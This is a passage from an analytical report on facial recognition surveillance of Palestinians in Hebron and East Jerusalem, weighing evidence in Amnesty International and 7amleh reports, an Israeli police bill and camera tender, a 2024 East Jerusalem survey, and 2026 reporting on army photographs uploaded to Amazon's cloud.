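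Amnesty International's criticism does not depend on proof that the cameras feed Mabat 2000. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should look for harm linked to their products, including harm that arises through their business partners. Neither company showed that it had done so for East Jerusalem, so this part of the criticism is well founded. It is still unknown whether the police use either company's cameras for facial recognition, and Amnesty describes only a "high risk" in TKH's case.

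### 7amleh's part, and who relies on whom

Amnesty International names eleven people and organisations as advisers on the report, including 7amleh, Breaking the Silence, Who Profits, the Tampere project and Rohan Talbot, who wrote on surveillance and the law of occupation in 2021. The advisory committee helped write the research questions and find witnesses and research partners. Amnesty does not say what each adviser contributed, so there is no basis for crediting part of the report to 7amleh.

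The footnotes show 7amleh's influence more clearly. Amnesty International cites 7amleh's 2021 study of East Jerusalem, under a slightly different title, on the spread of cameras after the second intifada (the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000) and again on repression after the protests of May 2021. It names Sophia Goodfriend as the study's author and also cites her 2022 article on Hebron in *Foreign Policy*. It cites Shtaya's article, which she wrote while working for 7amleh, for Wolf Pack's purpose and some of the figures on Jerusalem's cameras. Amnesty does not cite any of these works for its description of Red Wolf.

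One quotation may have come from Goodfriend's interviews. Amnesty International says an activist with Youth Against Settlements, a Hebron group, told it on 5 February 2023 that Palestinians had no influence over the system: "We don't vote for who uses it." But its footnote cites Goodfriend's *Foreign Policy* article from a year earlier, accessed on the same day. The matching dates suggest that Amnesty International took the words from the article, though the activist may have said the same thing twice. If they did come from the article, the two publications provide only one piece of evidence.

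7amleh later relied on Amnesty International in turn. *Israel's Surveillance Industry and Human Rights* (7amleh, 2023), published on 19 December, draws on scholarly writing, policy briefs and earlier research. It cites Amnesty International and quotes Shtaya, but does not name Red Wolf. 7amleh's December 2024 report on East Jerusalem also cites Amnesty International without naming Red Wolf.

7amleh is therefore not a separate source of evidence for Red Wolf. The direct evidence comes from three soldiers, all of whom reached Amnesty International through Breaking the Silence, and several Hebron residents. The residents' accounts are independent of the soldiers' and support the claim that soldiers can recognise people without seeing their papers. But residents can't see the soldier's screen, so they can't confirm the green light or that IDs are attached to faces. The evidence for Blue Wolf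 is better because the army acknowledged the app in an instructional video.

### Security, speed and contact with soldiers

The army justifies its measures in Hebron first by pointing to attacks. In 2015 Israeli soldiers and settlers faced a wave of stabbings and attempted stabbings, though some of the alleged attacks are disputed. The army then closed most of H2 to non-residents. In 2020 it said on its website that sensors in Hebron would help soldiers identify people and respond to incidents faster and at lower cost. Amnesty International accepts that every state has a duty to protect people under its control from violence, and that an occupying power may, and sometimes must, treat the occupied population differently from its own citizens.

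Some of the best evidence that the technology could benefit Palestinians comes from Breaking the Silence, which opposes the occupation. Before Blue Wolf, soldiers had to call an operations room to look someone up, and often held the person for a very long time while they waited. The commander said the green light shortened the process for the person crossing, though he added "in theory". In another testimony, soldiers at a West Bank junction threatened Palestinians with their weapons because they had no device to identify them with. Amnesty International presents this as a choice between surveillance and violence. The testimony also suggests that a working device might have spared those people the threat.

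But the same systems create contact between soldiers and civilians, as the drive to fill the Blue Wolf database did, and this has to be weighed against any time a scan saves at a turnstile. In September 2021 B'Tselem filmed soldiers who had lined up a family, including children, outside their home for photographs, despite a general's order to end such raids. An activist leading a tour of Hebron in June 2022 said a soldier scanned their face with a phone, then tied their hands, took them to an abandoned house and threatened to kill them.

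Less contact with soldiers can also leave people worse off. Two activists said residents used to get through Checkpoint 56 because soldiers vaguely recognised them or did not care enough to check. A system that recognises everyone leaves less room for such leniency. The time saved may also be small compared with the time lost to other restrictions. OCHA found that one detour around a closed part of Shuhada Street lengthened a walk of 100 to 200 metres to about three kilometres.

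Others object to the efficiency itself, as Nashif did in 2019. In a news extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OPT*, Breaking the Silence says that automated tools dehumanise Palestinians and make control over them "more and more efficient". The activist in Goodfriend's article objected that residents could not go to court to change the rules. In December 2023, 7amleh presented its objections as concerning an industry that affects people in other countries as well as Palestinians.

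Amnesty International also replies that security for settlers cannot justify the surveillance because the settlements are illegal under international law. This reply is weaker, because settlers are also civilians, and preventing someone from stabbing them is a legitimate aim even if they have no right to live there. The better question is whether the army needs this system. Ahmed, a resident, pointed out that Palestinians had already given biometric data for their identity cards. A gate that checked a face against the holder's own card could confirm that a person was a registered resident without running a search on everyone or storing unknown faces. It would be slower, and it would not identify someone who refused to show a card. The army would have to show that the current system's speed and ability to identify such people justify the extra searches and storage.

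It could do so with records that it probably has. The most useful would be:

- attacks at the six checkpoints with facial recognition and at the other 15, before and after installation, with an allowance for the army having probably equipped the most dangerous ones first
- waiting times at the same checkpoints
- the number of people refused passage, the reasons, and how many refusals were mistakes
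- attacks that a face search prevented and a card check would have missed

Without such figures, the claim that Red Wolf saves lives is plausible but unproven. Accounts from the soldiers and from one resident whom soldiers let through without papers give some support to the claim that it speeds up crossings, but nobody has published measurements of crossing times.

### Apartheid and the demands

In 2022, Amnesty International accused Israel of apartheid, by which it meant an institutionalised regime in which one racial group systematically oppresses and dominates another and intends to keep doing so. In 2023 it argued that facial recognition helps to maintain this regime, citing databases that contain only Palestinians and checkpoints that settlers don't have to cross. Israel rejects the accusation. Amnesty's fieldwork provides good evidence of unequal treatment at the checkpoints, but its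 claim about Israel's intent relies largely on the 2022 report.

The two organisations' demands overlap, but Amnesty International's go further:

| Subject | Amnesty International, May 2023 | 7amleh, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Ban one-to-many identification everywhere, by states and companies | Ban the sale of certain technologies |
| Exports | Ban exports of this technology and suspend supplies of military and security equipment to Israel | Introduce export controls |
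| Legal safeguards | Require assessments of the effect on racial equality until the ban takes effect | Pass privacy law |

Amnesty International also wants Israel to end the closures and dismantle the settlements. Its proposed ban would not cover one-to-one checks, so a gate could still compare a person's face with their card. Figures on prevented attacks would not change its main demand, because it regards one-to-many identification as mass surveillance and considers all mass surveillance disproportionate. It already held this view when the fieldwork began.

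7amleh's December 2023 demands are milder than the ban it supported in the 2021 open letter. Controls on Israeli exports could protect people in other countries, but they would not stop the army from using Red Wolf in Hebron. Privacy law would help there only if it bound the army, and Israel's existing privacy legislation did not stop the surveillance 7amleh described in 2021.

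## Police powers, wartime Jerusalem and cloud companies: September 2023 to December 2026

In September 2023, three months before its report on the surveillance industry, 7amleh warned against a bill that would let Israeli police use facial recognition cameras in public places. The police act under laws passed by the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, and Israel applies those laws in East Jerusalem as well as inside its own borders. The army, which uses Red Wolf, governs the rest of the West Bank by military order, so the bill would not have changed what soldiers may do at a checkpoint in Hebron.

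### The police bill

A ministerial committee approved the bill on 18 September, and 7amleh (2023) published its warning four days later. According to 7amleh, the bill would have let the police install the cameras in towns and cities across the country and collect people's biometric data there. Its main sponsors were Itamar Ben Gvir, the national security minister, and Yariv Levin, the justice minister. They said the bill was meant to fight organised crime in Palestinian communities in Israel, a reason 7amleh called a "pretext".

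7amleh objected that the police would need no warrant and that nobody would supervise them. A police officer of unspecified rank could switch on the cameras. The army, the intelligence agencies and other bodies chosen by the national security minister could access the information.

Fighting organised crime is a legitimate aim, and 7amleh gave no evidence that the ministers were insincere. But its objections about safeguards hold whatever their motives were. A government worried about gangs could require the police to get a judge's permission, specify the officer's rank and restrict the cameras to serious crime. Without such limits, the police could use the same cameras to identify people at a demonstration, which 7amleh also feared. It warned of blackmail too, but cited no case.

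The data sharing could also have connected the two legal systems. If police cameras recorded a Hebron resident visiting Jerusalem on a permit, the army could have added the picture to the files it keeps under military rule.

As of February 2026, the police still had no legal authority to use facial recognition cameras, according to *Revealed*, an investigation for the Israeli news organisation Shomrim (Blau and Dolev, 2026). The Knesset had passed a narrower law for Eagle Eye, a system that reads number plates and photographs the people in the car. (7amleh's "Hawk-Eye" appears to be the same system.) The justice ministry had originally wanted the law to authorise facial recognition too, but privacy concerns kept it out.

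### What the police run now

The police are buying the equipment anyway. Blau and Dolev obtained documents from a police tender that includes cameras designed for facial recognition. Each camera must be able to recognise at least 30 people in one image and work with "white" and "black" lists. Checking passers-by against a blacklist is one-to-many identification. Gil Gan-Mor, a lawyer who has worked on police use of AI for the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, thinks the police assume they will get the authority later.

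The tender grew out of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023, when gunmen attacked the police station in Sderot and the police could not access its cameras remotely. Afterwards the police decided to put the cameras at all their stations on one system. Several petitioners challenged the tender in court, and the police had to describe their existing network. At the end of 2024 it had 6,641 cameras from 26 formerly separate networks, and the police planned to add about 5,000 more. In July 2023 they had refused to tell the Knesset how many cameras Eagle Eye had, arguing that secrecy helped deterrence.

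About 2,500 of the cameras are in Jerusalem and 500 are elsewhere in the country, while the rest seem to belong to local authorities. If so, five out of six of the police's own cameras are in Jerusalem. The Jerusalem figure does not separate Palestinian neighbourhoods from Jewish ones. It also may include traffic cameras and cameras in police stations, so it can't be compared directly with the 400 to 1,000 cameras that other sources attribute to Mabat 2000.

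The network may matter more than the new cameras, because the police could extend facial recognition to much of it by adding software. Facial recognition software can also work on video from ordinary cameras, though less reliably, and the police wrote that one advantage of their current system was that it could integrate hundreds of outside applications, including facial recognition.

The police would then have a problem with false alerts. If each of the 6,641 cameras scanned 1,000 faces a day against a list of 10,000 people, with one false match per million comparisons, the police would get about 66,000 false alerts a day. Only the number of cameras is real; the other figures are assumptions. To make the system usable, the police would need a much shorter list or a much stricter threshold.

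All this is evidence of preparation rather than use. If Mabat 2000 recognises faces, as 7amleh and Amnesty International maintain, the police are exceeding their authority under the law as Blau and Dolev describe it. A police spokesperson told Blau and Dolev that the force does not comment on "operational methods and capabilities".

Gan-Mor considers legislation "critical" because he wants it to limit the police, while 7amleh feared that the 2023 bill would legalise intrusive surveillance. These views are compatible, since a law with strict limits would be very different from the bill 7amleh described. The lack of a law leaves a strong legal argument against using facial recognition, but the police have bought it anyway.

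### East Jerusalem after 7 October

The Gaza war began about two weeks after 7amleh's warning. In December 2024, 7amleh published a study of how surveillance and policing in East Jerusalem had changed since the start of the war. Its researchers interviewed 15 Palestinian residents aged 19 to 45 in July and August 2024, and surveyed another 502 through WhatsApp in September and October.

The interviewees talked mostly about checkpoints and phones. They said that officers at temporary barriers demanded people's phones, opened their messaging and social media apps, and read private conversations. A 26-year-old from Silwan knew many people who had been arrested over something police saw on Instagram or Telegram, and had left for Haifa when the war started, as had many other young people. A Palestinian student said that Jewish Israeli students at Hadassah College had also monitored classmates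 through fake profiles and given administrators a 55-page file of their posts. The college excluded one student for a semester after she changed her profile photo to one that read "I stand with Gaza".

The survey shows how far such experiences extended among a larger group:

| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Movement outside Jerusalem since the war began | 57.2% said it had changed |
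| Checkpoints or police presence in the neighbourhood | 52.7% had noticed a change |
| Safety when moving around the city | 30% felt not safe at all, 43.6% somewhat safe |
| Personal risk from using social media | 65.3% felt there was some |
| Censoring their own posts | About 41% did so |
| Deleting or hiding content over privacy concerns | 23.3% had done so |
| Being monitored on social media | 37% were concerned, 63% were not |
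| Surveillance in daily life | 16.7% were very concerned, 30.8% somewhat, 52.5% not at all |

None of the printed questions is about facial recognition, but 7amleh writes that the authorities have relied more on "biometric monitoring" since October 2023, citing a news item about the installation of new cameras. The 2021 interview study had the same gap.

7amleh also overstates some of its own results. It reports that 57.2 per cent had seen changes in their movement both inside and outside Jerusalem, but the question covered only movement outside the city. On policing, 7amleh asked whether anything had changed, not whether there were more officers or checkpoints, although in wartime respondents probably meant an increase. It found that 23.3 per cent had deleted or hidden content, but later says that "a quarter" of respondents deleted social media and messaging apps, which is a much bigger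 step than removing a post.

7amleh also quotes Ben Gvir as saying that Jewish Israeli lives are worth more than Palestinian lives, but the *Times of Israel* article it links to describes a different comparison, between Jews' right to life and Palestinians' freedom of movement. That is still a striking remark from the minister in charge of the police, but he was claiming that security takes priority over movement, as many governments do in some form.

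The most serious overstatement is that surveillance and policing "increased exponentially". Exponential growth means growing by the same proportion in each period, so demonstrating it requires measurements at several dates. 7amleh surveyed people once and had no comparable survey from before the war. Its best evidence of an increase comes from court figures. By 1 May 2024, prosecutors had issued 109 indictments against Jerusalem Palestinians for incitement to terrorism. From 2018 to 2022, they had filed 84 indictments for incitement against Jerusalem Palestinians and Palestinian citizens of Israel combined. These figures are good evidence of a steep rise in prosecutions for speech, but they don't measure the use of biometrics.

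The sample is not random either. A random sample of 502 people would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but people who answer a WhatsApp survey may differ from those who don't by an amount nobody can calculate. The bias could go either way, because residents angry about surveillance had more reason to answer, while those most afraid of it had good reason to ignore a message asking what they thought of the authorities. 7amleh also spread its respondents equally across age groups, which doesn't match the real population.

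Subject to those limits, the survey found that 52.5 per cent of respondents were not at all concerned about surveillance in daily life, which is hard to reconcile with 7amleh's conclusion that surveillance and policing had "stoked widespread fear". Nearly half were concerned, but only their share appears in 7amleh's text, while the majority's appears only in the chart. The effects described in the interviews were much more severe than those in the survey. All the interviewees avoided posting about the war and had lost income or education, whereas 59 per cent of survey respondents did not censor their posts at all. The interviewees were probably among the people most affected by the policing.

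The answers also conflict. If 65.3 per cent saw a personal risk in using social media and 63 per cent were unconcerned about being monitored there, at least 28 per cent must have given both answers. Some may have been more worried about employers or classmates than about the state. Others may already have stopped posting anything risky, or become used to being watched. Follow-up interviews with people who gave both answers could have distinguished these explanations, but 7amleh did its interviews before the survey.

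### Conditions or a ban

In the same study, 7amleh asked makers of surveillance technology to ensure that nobody uses their products to violate human rights. It named Cellebrite and NSO Group, which sell tools for getting into phones, and Oosto, formerly AnyVision. It also asked Meta, Microsoft and Google to prevent misuse of their computing infrastructure and AI. The study said companies should set firm limits on the use of their technology in occupied territory, either attaching conditions or "altogether banning" it where abuses are systemic, and disclose how it is used and overseen.

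In 2020 7amleh had asked companies for standards and audits, so the option of a ban went further. But 7amleh did not say which kinds of technology call for a ban and which call only for conditions. A supplier could accept the demand, write a clause against human rights violations into its contract and keep selling.

7amleh asked less of Israel than it had in 2020, when it wanted every camera removed. It now called on other governments and international bodies to investigate and apply diplomatic pressure. Al-Haq (2025), a Palestinian human rights organisation, was more specific a year later in a submission to a UN expert on freedom of assembly. It asked for an immediate moratorium on facial recognition of Palestinians in the West Bank, naming Mabat 2000, Blue Wolf and Red Wolf, and for an independent audit leading to the destruction of Wolf Pack. Destroying Wolf Pack matters because a moratorium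 alone would let the army keep the photographs it already has.

### 3.5 million photographs

Drawing on leaked documents and interviews with military sources, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in *The Guardian* on 16 November 2026 that the Israeli army had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024. An army department called Rolling Stone notified Amazon of the upload and wanted to use Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service, for a facial recognition project, according to *The Jerusalem Post*'s "IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims". The photographs went to a data centre near Tel Aviv.

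The army had been moving intelligence to Amazon under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Israel signed with Amazon and Google in 2021. In 2022, the trade publication Biometric Update noted that Nimbus training documents published by The Intercept mentioned face detection, which locates faces in an image. The documents leaked in 2026 concern facial recognition, which identifies whose faces they are.

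It is unclear exactly who appears in the 3.5 million photographs. The Rolling Stone system contains databases on Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) adds that the system's records cover millions of people and include identity card photographs, relatives, work permits and checkpoint crossings. During the invasion of Gaza, soldiers photographed displaced people at checkpoints and compared the pictures with military databases. Davies and Abraham could not establish whether those pictures were among the 3.5 million.

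Gaza had about 2.3 million people, so the army could not have reached 3.5 million with one picture of each. It probably either included people from the West Bank or had several pictures of many people. The identity card photographs and permit records make the West Bank explanation plausible but don't prove it.

The disclosure shows that a department with files on West Bank residents sought a commercial tool that could search millions of faces, but not that Red Wolf or Blue Wolf runs on Amazon's software. Records in Rolling Stone resemble those that soldiers described in Wolf Pack, but the news accounts do not connect the two. *The Jerusalem Post* describes the army's use of Amazon's technology partly as "experiments", and BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short digest of coverage in the newspaper *Haaretz*, says it is unclear whether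 the system ever became operational.

After the attack of 7 October, volunteers used Amazon Rekognition to compare images they had collected from Telegram, Twitter and TikTok with photographs of missing people. They identified about 60 of the missing within two weeks, according to Biometric Update's *Israel is using Amazon Rekognition to locate missing and dead*. The army also reportedly used the service to look for hostages and terrorism suspects.

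The volunteers' project is a good reason not to treat all one-to-many searches alike. Its database held photographs of missing people, supplied by their families or the government to help find them. The database *Rolling Stone* described covered much of a population, most of whom nobody was looking for. Mistakes in such a search can be serious. *The New York Times* reported in March 2024 that facial recognition in Gaza had led to wrongful detentions by misidentifying civilians as militants, although the later accounts do not attribute those errors to Rekognition.

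Amazon's cloud division told *The Guardian* that it had no "visibility" into what customers ran in its cloud and did not discuss customers without their consent. It also denied that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices, saying customers visited for routine briefings and meetings. The army told *The Jerusalem Post* that it would not discuss any contract or service it uses for operations, and neither it nor Amazon's cloud division denied the upload in these replies.

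Amazon's point about visibility is reasonable, since few customers would want a cloud provider reading their files. But Rolling Stone reportedly told the company what the photographs were for. If so, Amazon could have asked questions or refused without looking at any of them.

In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, after journalists reported that the unit had used the company's servers to store masses of intelligence on Palestinian civilians in the West Bank and Gaza. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, according to a +972 Magazine extract in 7amleh's *Digital Rights Weekly Update* (2026) for 13 to 19 February.

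7amleh's 2024 demands named Google but not Amazon, the other Nimbus contractor. The contract was already public then, though the upload was still secret. No response from 7amleh to the November disclosure appears in news searches, but it may have commented on its own website.

### 7amleh's work in 2025 and 2026

7amleh appears to have published no new field study of facial recognition in the West Bank or East Jerusalem after December 2024. Its publications on biometrics in early 2026 were mainly commentary on other people's reporting. *Digital Rights Weekly Update* (2026) for 23 to 29 January argued that companies and tools used on Palestinians in Gaza were spreading to American immigration enforcement and British policing. The British example came from Al Jazeera, which had confirmed with a police procurement agency that the Israeli firm Corsight AI was a subcontractor for facial recognition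 software. Al Jazeera wrote that the software "appears" to have been in use in Gaza already, but 7amleh dropped this qualification.

In the February update 7amleh called for "enforceable accountability", regulation and legal pressure, arguing that documenting abuses was no longer enough. In the same update it announced its annual report, *Hashtag Palestine 2025*, which described AI-powered surveillance as one part of a "structure of control" that also includes legislation, policing and the moderation of online platforms.

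The closest thing to new research is *Digital Domination*, a book of five papers that 7amleh (2026) launched with Birzeit University in June. It covers AI, surveillance and digital power in Palestine and elsewhere, which could include facial recognition. 7amleh's other work that year dealt with related problems. When hackers exposed the World Food Programme's data on about 600,000 Gaza households, 7amleh demanded an explanation in *The World Food Programme Must Ensure the Protection of the Palestinian Data* (2026). The agency said the data included names, identity numbers, phone numbers and locations. In its quarterly report (2026) on censorship, incitement and hate speech on social media, 7amleh counted 308 digital rights violations from July to September.
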